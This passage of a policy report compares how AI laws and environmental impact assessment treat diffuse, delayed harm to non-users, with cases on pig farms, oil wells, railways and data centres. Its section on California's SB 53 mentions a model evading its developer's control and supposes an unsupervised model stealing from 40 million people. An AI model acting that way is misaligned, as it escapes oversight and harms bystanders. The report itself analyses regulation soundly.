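These risks mostly threaten people who never used the model, such as victims of an engineered pathogen or hospital patients during a cyberattack. In this respect, the Code protects third parties better than most of the EU's high-risk list does.

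Signatories must also list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to "the environment" and to "non-human welfare". The second phrase presumably refers mainly to animals, which the EU's high-risk categories do not cover. But a listed risk counts as systemic only if the provider concludes that it meets the Act's definition, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

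The Code then lists six features that strengthen the case for calling a risk systemic. Three suit slow or widely spread harm: the risk grows with the number of people the model reaches, it can set off other risks, and it is hard or impossible to reverse. Two others, speed and the potential for a few actors or events to cause disproportionate damage, suit the opposite kind. The sixth is that the risk grows with the model's capabilities.

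The loss of public answers on sites such as Stack Overflow could meet several of these standards. Better models draw more people away, the effect grows with the number of users, and a community of volunteers is hard to rebuild. The loss is caused by millions of users together rather than by a few actors doing great damage, but a provider could still reasonably call it a risk to society as a whole.

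Suppose farmers follow a chatbot's irrigation advice and slowly empty an aquifer. The damage may be irreversible, but an older and weaker model could probably have given the same advice, so the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities. It therefore falls outside the definition, regardless of how many farmers are involved or how large the aquifer is.

One reason to prioritise fast-moving risks is that they may develop too quickly to stop, whereas slow ones leave time to respond. This assumes that somebody is watching for the slow ones. The Code requires monitoring after a model's release, and a provider that wanted to look for ecological damage would find plenty of prompts in its list of possible sources of risk, which includes the number of end-users, interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the "ecological environment".

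The Code also treats uncertainty differently from Canada's questionnaire, in which a department that cannot predict an effect records the lowest score. Signatories to the EU Code recognise the precautionary principle, particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment, and this gives them a reason to keep investigating effects they cannot predict. They also accept that they should extrapolate from current adoption rates when identifying risks. However, the precautionary principle is in the Code's preamble and does not specify what signatories should do about any particular risk.

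One shortcut in the Code could allow cumulative harm. A provider may compare a new model with an earlier one whose risks it has already found acceptable. If the provider foresees no materially different way for a given risk to arise, and the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, the new model counts as "similarly safe" and can qualify for lighter treatment. This is sensible for bioweapons, where the question is whether the new model makes an attack easier. But if each model added the same small amount of environmental damage, each would look as safe as the last while the total damage kept rising.

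The Code lists the environment among its examples, which gives some support to Hacker and colleagues' argument that AI's use of energy and water already counts as systemic risk. The support is limited because a signatory has to consider the environment but can conclude that the risk is not systemic and go no further. It can't do that with the four mandatory risks.

### Catastrophe thresholds in California and New York

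California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also concentrate on the most advanced models, but they set numerical thresholds for harm. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident".

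The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Bystanders count towards the 50 just as users do, so they get full protection, but nature gets almost none. If an incident killed a company's farmed salmon, their value would count towards the $1 billion, but the loss of wild fish in the open sea would count only if it also damaged somebody's property.

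A single-incident threshold can cover some diffuse harms. Suppose a model running without oversight breaks into a payment network and takes $30 from each of 40 million people. The losses total $1.2 billion and come from one incident, so they exceed the threshold. The threshold can also cover delayed harm. If a radiological attack gave 60 people cancer twenty years later, their illnesses would still arise from a single incident, although proving the connection would be difficult.

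The threshold fails when no single event causes the harm. If the same model committed 1,000 separate thefts over a year, taking $2 million each time, the total would be $2 billion, but the law leaves room to argue over whether the thefts form one incident or a thousand. Harm from ordinary use is clearly excluded. The White House's estimate of $3.8 billion in excess rent in a single year is nearly four times the property threshold, but no incident occurred, and advising landlords on prices is not one of the three kinds of conduct. Residents could also lose any amount of sleep because of a navigation app without an incident occurring.

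The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It did not limit the damage to a single incident, so it might have allowed the 1,000 thefts to be counted together. It would not have covered the harm to tenants or trout because, like California's definition, it required a weapon or conduct that would be a crime. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing amendments with legislators, and the amended version largely follows California's definition.

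These laws target catastrophes, and their drafters wanted a narrow trigger. Developers can plan for a cyberattack, and authorities can investigate one, far more easily than either could deal with a slow rise in rents. The thresholds become a problem only if people treat them as a general measure of how much harm AI does.

### South Korea, Brazil and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a "high-impact" category similar to the EU's high-risk list. It covers AI that could significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and lending. Unlike the EU's Act, the Korean Act defines "affected persons", who can ask for an explanation of an AI system's result where that is technically and reasonably possible. But the definition covers only people whose life, safety or rights the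 system significantly affects, so a resident who sleeps slightly worse because of passing traffic would struggle to qualify.

Brazil's Bill 2338, which the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies, comes closer to a test for diffuse harm. The Senate's text lists high-risk uses and sets criteria for adding more. Regulators would consider how many people a system affects, how large an area it covers, how long and how often it operates, and how irreversible the damage is. The bill also gives rights to affected groups as well as individuals, and names environmental protection among its founding principles. The criteria on numbers and area would suit the navigation app well. The criteria deal less well with delayed harm, since the one on duration covers how long a system operates rather than how long its damage takes to appear.

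Colorado's 2024 AI Act can put a system in the high-risk tier for a harm other than the one the system causes. The Act covers AI that is a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and housing, including their "cost or terms". Rent-setting software could therefore be high-risk in Colorado, although it would probably be minimal-risk in the EU. But the Act's main duty is to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. A landlord whose software overcharged every tenant in a building by the same $70 a month could meet that duty in full, because the overcharge would not discriminate against anyone. Colorado's legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026 and have since moved to replace it with a narrower law.

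None of these schemes requires anyone to add up the harm from separate systems, so fifty systems that each cost a bystander €0.50 would all pass individually under every scheme.

| Scheme | Status | Basis of sorting | Whose harm counts | Scale, delay and reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's impact assessment | In force for federal departments | Points from a questionnaire | Mainly clients; ecosystems through two questions | Share of clients covered, duration and reversibility; unknown answers score lowest |
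| US memo M-24-10 | Replaced in April 2025 | The AI's role in a decision and what it could harm | People, climate and environment, infrastructure, strategic assets | Names irreversible environmental damage; no rule on scale or delay |
| US memo M-25-21 | In force for federal agencies | The AI's role in a decision and what it could harm | People, infrastructure, strategic assets | Effect must be significant; no rule on delay or reversibility |
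| EU systemic risk and Code of Practice | Law in force; signing the Code is voluntary | Capability of the model | The public; environment and non-human welfare as examples to consider | Reach, speed and irreversibility strengthen the case |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Training compute and the developer's revenue | People killed or seriously injured; property owners | More than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident; no time limit |
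| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | Area of use; training compute for some safety duties | People whose life, safety or rights are at stake | Effect must be significant; no rule on delay or reversibility in the definition |
| Brazil's Bill 2338 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024, then sent to the Chamber of Deputies | Listed uses, with criteria for adding more | People and groups; environment among the principles | Number of people, area, length of operation and irreversibility |
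| Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Postponed to June 2026; legislators have moved to replace it | The AI's role in important decisions about consumers | Consumers who face discrimination | No rule on any of the three |

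## How does environmental impact assessment treat effects beyond the project, and how well does it work?

Lawmakers dealt with slow, widely shared harm long before anyone regulated AI. The United States passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1970, and most countries now require some form of environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely environmental effects done before the project is approved. An EIA covers effects on the project's surroundings, including harm that matters only in combination with other projects. Assessments make likely harm public and often improve a project's design. But their forecasts are rough, authorities seldom check them afterwards, and many small projects are never assessed.

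### A pig farm, step by step

Suppose a farmer in the EU wants to build sheds for 2,500 pigs beside a peat bog. Five pig farms already operate nearby, and ammonia from their manure drifts onto the bog, where it feeds grasses that crowd out the moss.

The first step is screening, which determines whether the farm needs an EIA. The European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires one for any farm with more than 3,000 places for production pigs. For smaller intensive farms, the authorities decide case by case or by national thresholds. An authority that examines the case must consider how likely the impact is, how large an area and how many people it would affect, when it would begin, how long it would last and whether it is reversible. It must also consider the combined impact with other existing or approved projects, so the five neighbouring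 farms count. The authority normally has 90 days to decide, and it must publish its main reasons whether or not it requires an EIA.

If the authority requires an EIA, the farmer pays experts to write the report. Scoping determines what they have to study. The possible subjects listed in the directive are human health, biodiversity, land, soil, water, air, climate, property, cultural heritage, landscape, and the interactions between them. The list doesn't include the welfare of the 2,500 pigs, which the report treats mainly as a source of ammonia, slurry and smell.

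The experts then describe the baseline, meaning the present state of the bog and how it would probably change if nobody built the farm. The baseline can hide old damage. If five farms have already made the moss retreat, a report that measures the sixth farm's effect against today's bog will show only a small further loss.

The experts next predict the project's effects. They might estimate how many kilograms of nitrogen will settle on each hectare of bog every year and how that will affect the moss. The report must cover indirect, cumulative and long-term effects and disclose the main uncertainties. Canada's questionnaire for government AI systems, by contrast, gives unknown effects the lowest score.

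The report must also describe the reasonable alternatives that the developer studied, such as another site or filters that remove ammonia from the air leaving the sheds. The developer chooses which alternatives to study, so the report may leave out the option of a farm with half as many pigs.

The public gets at least 30 days to comment on the report. The authority then writes a reasoned conclusion about the farm's effects and takes it into account when deciding whether to approve the farm. EIA law doesn't stop the authority from approving a farm that will ruin the bog, although habitat law might. If the authority approves the farm, it can attach conditions, such as requiring the filters. Each member state decides how to monitor serious harm and for how long.

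### Tiers of projects

EIA is also tiered. In the EU, assessment is mandatory for large works such as oil refineries, motorways and big dams, while smaller or less dangerous projects are screened first to decide whether they need one. The United States has three levels of review under NEPA. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), the expected significance of an action's effects determines how much review it gets. A categorical exclusion lets an agency skip the study for a type of action that normally has no significant effect. An environmental assessment is a short study, and an environmental impact statement is the full one.

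Most federal actions get the lightest form of review, the categorical exclusion. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cited an official estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full environmental impact statements.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*, agencies generally prepare an environmental assessment, the middle level of review, when they expect no significant impact or don't know how significant the effects are. Uncertainty about a project's effects is therefore a reason to study them, a feature that AI laws mostly lack.

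| | EU AI Act, high-risk tier | EU EIA directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the tier | The provider, under official supervision | For screened projects, a public authority |
| What can suffer the harm | People's health, safety and fundamental rights | People, wildlife, land, water, air, climate, property and heritage |
| Effects of other activities | No rule | Existing and approved projects count |
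| Timing and reversibility | Reversibility matters when the Commission adds a use | Onset, duration, frequency and reversibility matter in screening |
| Reasons for a lighter tier | Available to authorities on request | Public |
| What the upper tier brings | Requirements for the system and its deployers | A public study before the decision |

The directive's lists are also closed, and they leave some of the same gaps as the AI Act. They include fish farms, fishing harbours and fish-meal factories but not fishing, so the trawler with AI-assisted sonar is not covered by the directive either. A project must also involve construction or some other intervention in the natural surroundings, which excludes a navigation app even if it redirects a lot of traffic.

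### Taking part without proving harm

The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty that the EU and most European countries have joined, gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge them in court. The directive applies those rights to EIA. Anyone who is likely to be affected by a project or has an interest in the decision may comment. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements automatically count as having an interest, both for commenting and for going to court, so a bird society could challenge the pig farm without finding a member who lives beside it.

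Individuals can find it harder to bring a case, because member states may require them to show a sufficient interest or an infringed right. Animal groups have also used these rules. Stichting Varkens in Nood ("Pigs in Distress"), a Dutch foundation, joined others in challenging a permit for a sow farm. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in that case that such organisations don't lose access to the courts by failing to comment earlier.

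The United States has not joined the Aarhus Convention. Anyone there may comment on a draft impact statement, but a party that sues must show an injury, and an organisation normally has to find a member who has suffered one. In a memo, the Republican majority on the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) stresses that activist groups, not individual members of the public, start most NEPA lawsuits. The Republicans regard this as evidence of abuse, but it is the result the Aarhus approach is meant to produce.

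These rights let outsiders raise a harm that the developer left out, although harm to an ecosystem will be raised only if an organisation has enough money and interest to act on its behalf. Residents of a street that a navigation app has filled with cars have no similar chance under the AI Act, because there is no draft decision for them to comment on.

### Assessing the plan before the projects

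An EIA of a sixth pig farm near a bog comes late, because the first five may already emit as much ammonia as the bog can tolerate. The sixth farmer can fairly ask why they alone should be held responsible for the damage.

Strategic environmental assessment is meant to deal with this by studying a plan or programme before officials adopt it. A 2001 EU directive requires it for plans in fields such as agriculture, fisheries, energy and transport when they set the framework for later projects, and the study must cover cumulative effects. A regional farming plan could, for example, cap the total ammonia reaching the bog. Officials would then compare each application with what remained under the cap, which is far easier than deciding whether one more farm would cause too much harm.

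*Analysis of environmental assessment regimes in jurisdictions outside the UK*, published by the Office for Environmental Protection, a British watchdog, reports that strategic assessments in Australia are mostly voluntary. Developers have an incentive to use them because projects under an endorsed plan need only a simplified EIA. However, national law requires a strategic assessment for every fishery that the federal government manages and every fishery that exports its catch. Because this assessment covers the whole fishery, it could protect fish from a trawler whether or not the crew uses AI to find them.

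Duinker and Greig, two Canadian specialists, argued in *The impotence of cumulative effects assessment in Canada* (2006) that studies of single projects could not deal with cumulative effects properly and that governments should study whole regions instead.

Strategic assessment applies only where somebody has made a plan. It does not cover six farmers who each decide to keep more pigs, or fifty companies that each release an AI system. Evidence that it improves the environment is also thin. The Office for Environmental Protection's comparison credits it with better outcomes, including for cumulative impacts, but as part of a description of the Australian policy, not as a measured result. The effect would be difficult to measure because nobody knows what would have been built in a region without the plan.

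### How accurate the predictions are

Very few people have checked EIA forecasts on a large scale, although doing so sounds simple once a project has been built.

The best-known American audit, led by Paul Culhane, sampled 239 forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements and compared them with what happened (*The precision and accuracy of U.S. environmental impact statements*, 1987). Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained a number. Only about 30% came close to the outcome without some qualification. Few were clearly wrong, partly because a forecast as vague as "some increase in traffic" is very hard to disprove.

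Ralf Buckley's national audit, *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), avoided that problem by testing only predictions that gave numbers. Buckley scored each prediction by how close it came to the measured impact, and the average score was 44%. The average was 33% where the harm was more severe than predicted and 53% where it was as predicted or milder, so reports were least reliable where the public most needed a warning. Average accuracy across all projects may have been lower, because Buckley could use only projects with adequate monitoring data, and operators who monitor carefully may also predict carefully.

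Both audits are more than thirty years old, and computer models of noise and air pollution have improved since, but newer work on wildlife is discouraging. *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms* (Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) compared assessments made before construction with bird deaths at 20 wind farms in southern Spain, and found that the assessed risk did not predict the deaths. One reason may be that danger varies from turbine to turbine, while the assessments rated whole sites. *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties at wind farms* (Lintott and colleagues, 2016) reported a similar result for bats in Britain. Even where assessors had correctly identified a high risk, the protective measures did not avert it.

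Wind farms are a fairly easy test of impact forecasts because the turbines stay in one place, the harm is quick, and surveyors can count dead birds on the ground. Forecasts of slow or scattered harm are probably no better, but fewer people can check them.

A poor forecast can still be useful if it leads a developer to look for a problem and fix it, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a project's benefits exceed its harm.

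### Small projects and split projects

The duty to consider cumulative effects has been easier to write into law than to enforce. Cooper and Sheate (2002), in *Cumulative effects assessment*, reviewed 50 British environmental statements. Twenty-four mentioned cumulative effects or impacts, and only nine discussed them, mostly without numbers. Practice has improved since then, at least on paper, because planning authorities and courts now expect a section on the subject. But each developer still has to describe the effects of other developers' projects, often without their data.

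Many projects are never assessed. *Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward et al., 2019) used maps to show that Australians cleared more than 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat for threatened species between 2000 and 2017. More than 93% of that area was cleared in pieces that landowners and developers had not referred to the federal government for assessment. Some of that clearing may not have needed a referral, and a map of potential habitat will include places where the species no longer lived.

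In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice found that peat extraction in Ireland had gone ahead without a single EIA because each site fell below the Irish size thresholds. Meanwhile, the country steadily lost bogs worth conserving. The court held that a member state may not set thresholds that ignore cumulative effects, and that developers may not avoid the EIA directive by splitting a project into parts.

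Developers can be tempted to split a project wherever a threshold exists. A farmer who wants 4,000 pigs could apply for 2,000 this year and another 2,000 three years later, keeping each application below the threshold for mandatory assessment. The authority must consider the whole project and other approved projects during screening, so it can prevent this, but only if it notices that the applications are connected.

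### Whether decisions change, and what it costs

The number of refusals is a poor measure of whether EIA works. A developer who expects objections may move a road before applying, and the record will then show an approval with no objections. Nielsen, Christensen and Kørnøv (2005) found a similar effect in Denmark, where developers often improved a project during screening, before any full assessment. Cashmore and colleagues (2004), reviewing the research in *The interminable issue of effectiveness*, concluded that EIA usually has a moderate influence and changes a project's design more often than the decision. None of these studies has a proper control group. Countries require EIA for their largest and most harmful projects, so a comparison with unassessed projects would mostly reflect those differences in size and harm.

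The time, length and expense of assessments are easier to measure, but the figures depend on which projects are included. In the United States, full impact statements took an average of 4.5 years, and a quarter took more than six, according to a report cited by TechInformed from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, the office that oversees NEPA. The 656 statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 575 pages, according to the House Natural Resources Committee's memo. Official guidance had suggested a normal length of under 150 pages, or under 300 for unusually complex projects. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement.

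However, Fleischman and colleagues (2020) found that only 1.9% of 33,976 US Forest Service decisions required a full environmental impact statement. The median review of any kind took 131 days. A 1996 study for the European Commission found that EIA in Europe usually cost less than 1% of a project's capital cost.

Lawsuits add to the delay. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours faster building, examined NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of them. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the environmental review and the end of the case. An opponent who is likely to lose can therefore still delay a project for years, whether it is a wind farm or an oil pipeline. The law itself does not cause all of the delay. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) looked at about 41,000 Forest Service decisions and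 blamed many of the slow ones on tight budgets, staff turnover and late information from applicants.

### An oil well and a railway

Courts have disagreed about how far an assessment must follow a project's consequences. Horse Hill Developments wanted to pump oil from six wells in Surrey, England, for 20 years. Its EIA covered the greenhouse gases that the site itself would release, about 141,000 tonnes over the project's life, but left out those from burning the oil, about 10.6 million tonnes, or 75 times as much. Surrey County Council accepted the assessment and gave permission, and a local resident, Sarah Finch, challenged the decision in court.

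In *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court ruled by three to two that the council had acted unlawfully by approving oil wells without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The majority treated the issue as one of cause and effect. Both sides agreed that someone would inevitably burn the oil, and an established method could estimate the emissions. The location of the burning made no difference, because indirect effects often occur away from their source. The council could still approve the wells, but it had to know and publish the consequences first.

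The majority also set a limit. Steel has many uses, and an authority might reasonably decide that nobody could meaningfully estimate the emissions from every car or aircraft that contains it. This difficulty does not arise with oil, which has one overwhelmingly likely use.

Lord Sales, dissenting, thought that a county council was the wrong body to judge emissions from burning oil, because central government deals with them through national policy. Courts have since followed the majority's view. The High Court overturned permission for a coal mine in Cumbria in September 2024, and a Scottish court ruled in January 2025 that the approvals for the Rosebank and Jackdaw oil and gas fields were unlawful.

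The US Supreme Court reached a very different result over a proposed railway in Utah, about 88 miles long, that would connect the oil wells of the Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal Surface Transportation Board had prepared an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that the board had not properly studied how extra drilling would affect plants and animals, or how extra refining would affect people living near Gulf Coast refineries.

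The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The Court held that the Board did not have to consider upstream or downstream projects separate in time or place from the railway, and that courts must give agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that "a 1970 legislative acorn" had grown into "a judicial oak" that hinders construction, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway over harm the oil might cause.

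Distant or delayed effects can still count under the ruling if the project itself causes them. The law firm Hogan Lovells quotes a passage in which the Court accepts that a project's own effects may count even if they extend beyond its site or "materialize later in time". If runoff from the track slowly poisoned a river fifty miles away, the Board would still have to consider it. The oil wells fall outside the Board's review because they are separate projects under someone else's control. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, read the ruling as excusing agencies from studying effects outside their control.

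The cases differ in their facts, since the Surrey company would have produced the oil and the railway would only have carried it. But the rulings also start from different ideas of what an assessment is for. The British majority wanted the public to know the consequences before a decision was made, while the American Court wanted each agency to study what it could control, which is close to Lord Sales's argument in *Finch*.

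That argument works well if another body examines the rest. Utah can regulate the wells and other agencies can regulate the refineries, but each will look only at its own part. The Board itself estimated that burning the oil could release up to about 53 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. That figure matters to anyone deciding whether to open up the basin, but no single permit covers that decision.

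### Data centres

Data centres are the part of AI that EIA can cover most easily, because they are buildings. They use large amounts of electricity, and many also use water for cooling. Their neighbours may be exposed to noise from the cooling equipment and exhaust from diesel generators, which operators keep for power cuts and test regularly.

How large a project's effects look depends on what the assessment includes. Shehabi and colleagues (2024), at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more. An assessment that counted only on-site use would miss more than nine-tenths of the water. It could also exaggerate a local problem, since Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that most data centres in the state use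 no more water than a large office building, although a few use much more.

Air pollution from data centres' backup generators is an example of a cumulative effect. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han et al., 2024) estimates that pollution from all such generators in Virginia would have a health cost of $220 million to $300 million a year, spread over several states, if they emitted 10% of what their permits allow. The estimate is rough because it changes in proportion to that assumed percentage. But an official who considers one generator permit at a time would see only a small fraction of the total cost.

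Whether a data centre needs an EIA depends heavily on where it is. The EU directive has no category for data centres. Authorities may treat one as an industrial estate or an urban development, which they screen case by case, or it may include a project that always requires an EIA, such as a power station with a heat output of at least 300 megawatts. Britain kept rules based on the directive when it left the EU, and whether they require an EIA for a data centre is similarly open to dispute. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) reports that the campaign group Foxglove is preparing to challenge a council in Bedfordshire that approved a large data centre without a formal EIA. Foxglove argues that the council did not adequately assess the greenhouse gas emissions.

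Scotland has removed much of the uncertainty about which data centres need an EIA. The Scottish Government's *Direction for new data centres* (2026) announced a direction in September that requires one for every new data centre with a power capacity above 50 megawatts. Authorities still screen smaller ones individually. A fixed threshold is simple, but developers may propose projects just below it. When English planning rules sent solar farms above 50 megawatts to central government for approval, many developers proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts. A Scottish council could still require an EIA for a 49-megawatt data centre, particularly if the same company planned another next door.

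The scope of an environmental review depends on what counts as the project, as a dispute in California shows. In September 2026 a judge ruled that Imperial County must prepare a full environmental report on a data centre complex and could not review its components in isolation (Dodd, 2026, *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*). The county had treated the permits as routine approvals that involve no discretion, which California law exempts from this review.

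Even a thorough EIA of a data centre will contain little about what customers do with the computers. Under the distinction in *Finch*, computing is more like steel than oil, since the same servers can run a cancer study one day and search for gas deposits the next. A planning authority could reasonably conclude that it cannot estimate the effects of those uses. Emissions from the data centre's electricity are easier to estimate, because the operator knows roughly how much electricity it will need and the emissions depend largely on how that electricity is generated.

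### What fast-track permitting removes

The US federal government has moved in the opposite direction from Scotland. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a change expected to produce leaner reviews, according to *Shifts in NEPA Affecting Data Center Development* (2025). The law and those regulations together had required agencies to consider direct, indirect and cumulative effects, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). The statute now refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Agencies can still study cumulative effects under that wording, but no government-wide rule requires them to.

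Congress amended NEPA in 2023 and again in 2025, according to Power Magazine. The 2025 amendment lets developers pay a fee for a faster review. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan aimed to remove NEPA barriers to data centres, according to Journal-News' *With AI plan, Trump keeps chipping away at a foundational environmental law*. An executive order in the same month created a fast track for data centres that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million. The order promotes categorical exclusions for them and presumes that federal funding of less than half the cost does not trigger NEPA, according to Compute Law Blog. Scotland, by contrast, uses size to identify the data centres that need more study.

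On 3 December 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The Act exempts projects with limited federal involvement from NEPA review, tightens agencies' deadlines and generally requires opponents to sue within 150 days, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews for energy and infrastructure* (2026). Opponents previously had up to six years in many cases. The Act also aims to make data centres pay for the energy they use, which addresses one cost to bystanders, but it reduces scrutiny of other effects on them.

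Supporters and critics disagree about the law's environmental effects as well as its fairness. C2ES Action (2026), the advocacy partner of a climate policy organisation, commissioned modelling in which the law lowers electricity prices and cuts the power sector's carbon emissions, because clean energy projects also get their permits sooner. Seventeen state attorneys general raised legal concerns, including about the limits on court review. *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* (Sankar, 2026), written for the environmental law group Earthjustice, argued that a right to an assessment means little if nobody can enforce it. The courts had already moved partway towards weaker enforcement. *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that after the Utah railway case an approval can stand while the agency corrects a flawed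 review.

Both sides could be right, since a faster process helps both wind farms and gas plants, and the net effect will depend on which ones developers propose. The risk is greatest for slow or unfamiliar harm. People may not notice within 150 days of an approval that wells are running low, and if the agency never prepared a study, they will have no forecast to compare with what happens.

The effect on data centres is limited, however, because many are privately funded, stand on private land and need no major federal permit, so NEPA never applied to them. State laws such as California's still do, as the Imperial County case shows, but states such as Texas have no general equivalent. A large data centre there may need permits for its air emissions or water, but no one has to study the project as a whole.

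The *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill before Congress, would have the Environmental Protection Agency study the combined environmental impacts of AI data centres and their energy supply, and set up a system for reporting AI's environmental impacts. It would not block or delay any project, but it would give officials deciding on a new data centre a national figure to compare it with, which an assessment of a single data centre can't provide.

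## Why should effects on non-users count at all?

Environmental assessment law covers wildlife and long-delayed damage, which the AI Act mostly leaves out. Legislators who wanted to change the Act would have to show both that these effects matter and that AI law should deal with them. Many people accept that the effects matter but want other laws to handle them. The British government's 2023 white paper on AI called sustainability and similar challenges "important issues to consider" but "outside of the scope" of its proposals, as the law lecturer Louise Du Toit points out in Global Government Forum's *AI laws overlook environmental damage* (2026).

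The arguments for counting effects on non-users are based on consent, economic efficiency, justice to future people, and the value of animals and ecosystems. Each argument is a stronger reason to protect some non-users than others.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

A driver who turns on a navigation app accepts a small risk of a bad route in return for a quicker journey. Residents of the street it sends drivers down get only the noise, and they never agreed to it. According to the argument from consent, harm to the residents therefore needs more justification than the same harm to the driver, who could have left the app off.

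Users often have less choice than this suggests. An employee may have to use whatever software the employer buys, and few people read the terms of service. That is a reason to protect users better, but it doesn't help the residents.

A more serious problem is that the argument seems to rule out too much. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. If it were wrong to impose a risk on anyone who hadn't agreed to it, almost everything people do would be wrong. We tolerate ordinary traffic partly because the risk is mutual: the residents of one street drive down other people's streets. Mutual risk is a much weaker reason to accept thousands of extra cars a day on one street so that people elsewhere can save three minutes. It doesn't justify harm to fish or to people not yet born, because they impose no risk on today's drivers.

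Perhaps bystanders would accept these effects if asked, because they also gain from useful AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case where this reasoning works, in which a patient arrives at hospital unconscious and needs heart surgery at once. The surgeon may treat the patient as having consented, because the operation is in the patient's own interest. The reasoning fits less well in a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which a gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift hits someone on the head. The person is richer overall but has still suffered a harm. A resident who gets cheaper deliveries along with the traffic is more like the person hit by the gold bar, because the deliveries didn't depend on sending commuters down that street.

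So the argument from consent supports a duty to justify large, one-sided risks to the bystanders who bear them, though it doesn't give them a veto. A company can't fulfill that duty without finding out who those bystanders are.

### Too much of a harmful activity

The efficiency argument for counting effects on non-users applies whether or not anyone consents. Suppose a short cut saves each driver time worth €1. While the street is quiet, one more car costs each of its 40 households €0.01, or €0.40 in total, so the trip is worth making. Once the street is busy, one more car costs each household €0.05, or €2 in total. Drivers still take the short cut because it saves them €1, but each trip now leaves people €1 worse off overall. Ignoring an externality therefore leads to too much of the harmful activity, although the best amount of traffic is not zero.

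Governments have endorsed this reasoning, but cautiously. The UN's 1992 Rio Declaration says they should promote "the internalization of environmental costs" because polluters should in principle pay. The International Court of Justice considered the polluter-pays principle in its climate opinion of July 2025 but declined to apply it, because the climate treaties don't contain it and states have not accepted that it binds them without a treaty.

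Efficiency also leaves out things many people care about. Economists often measure a harm by what people would pay to avoid it, so the same noise can count for less on a poor street than on a rich one. And when rent-setting software makes a tenant overpay by $70, the landlord gains $70, so the overpayment is not an efficiency loss. The loss comes from flats that stand empty and tenants who move further from work, and it may be small compared with the total overpayment. Anyone who thinks the overpayment itself is wrong needs an argument about fairness.

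The efficiency argument, however, can cover losses that the argument from consent struggles with. Programmers have no right to free answers from strangers, so a chatbot user who stops posting on Stack Overflow imposes nothing on them. But public answers benefit other readers, and users who ignore that benefit will post too little. This reasoning supports taxes or liability at least as well as a risk tier.

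### What the present owes to future people

People born a century from now can't consent to what we do today or pay us to stop. The argument from justice is that when a person is born is no better a reason to ignore their suffering than where they are born. The International Court of Justice described present generations as "trustees of humanity" who should pass on dignified living conditions. In Wales, the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to seek to meet present needs without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own.

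Neither text would have much direct effect on an AI system. A Welsh council buying one would have to consider the long term, but the Act puts no such duty on the vendor. The Court's opinion is advisory and concerns the duties of states. It treats fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting other rules, and the United Nations text states that such principles are not "standalone obligations".

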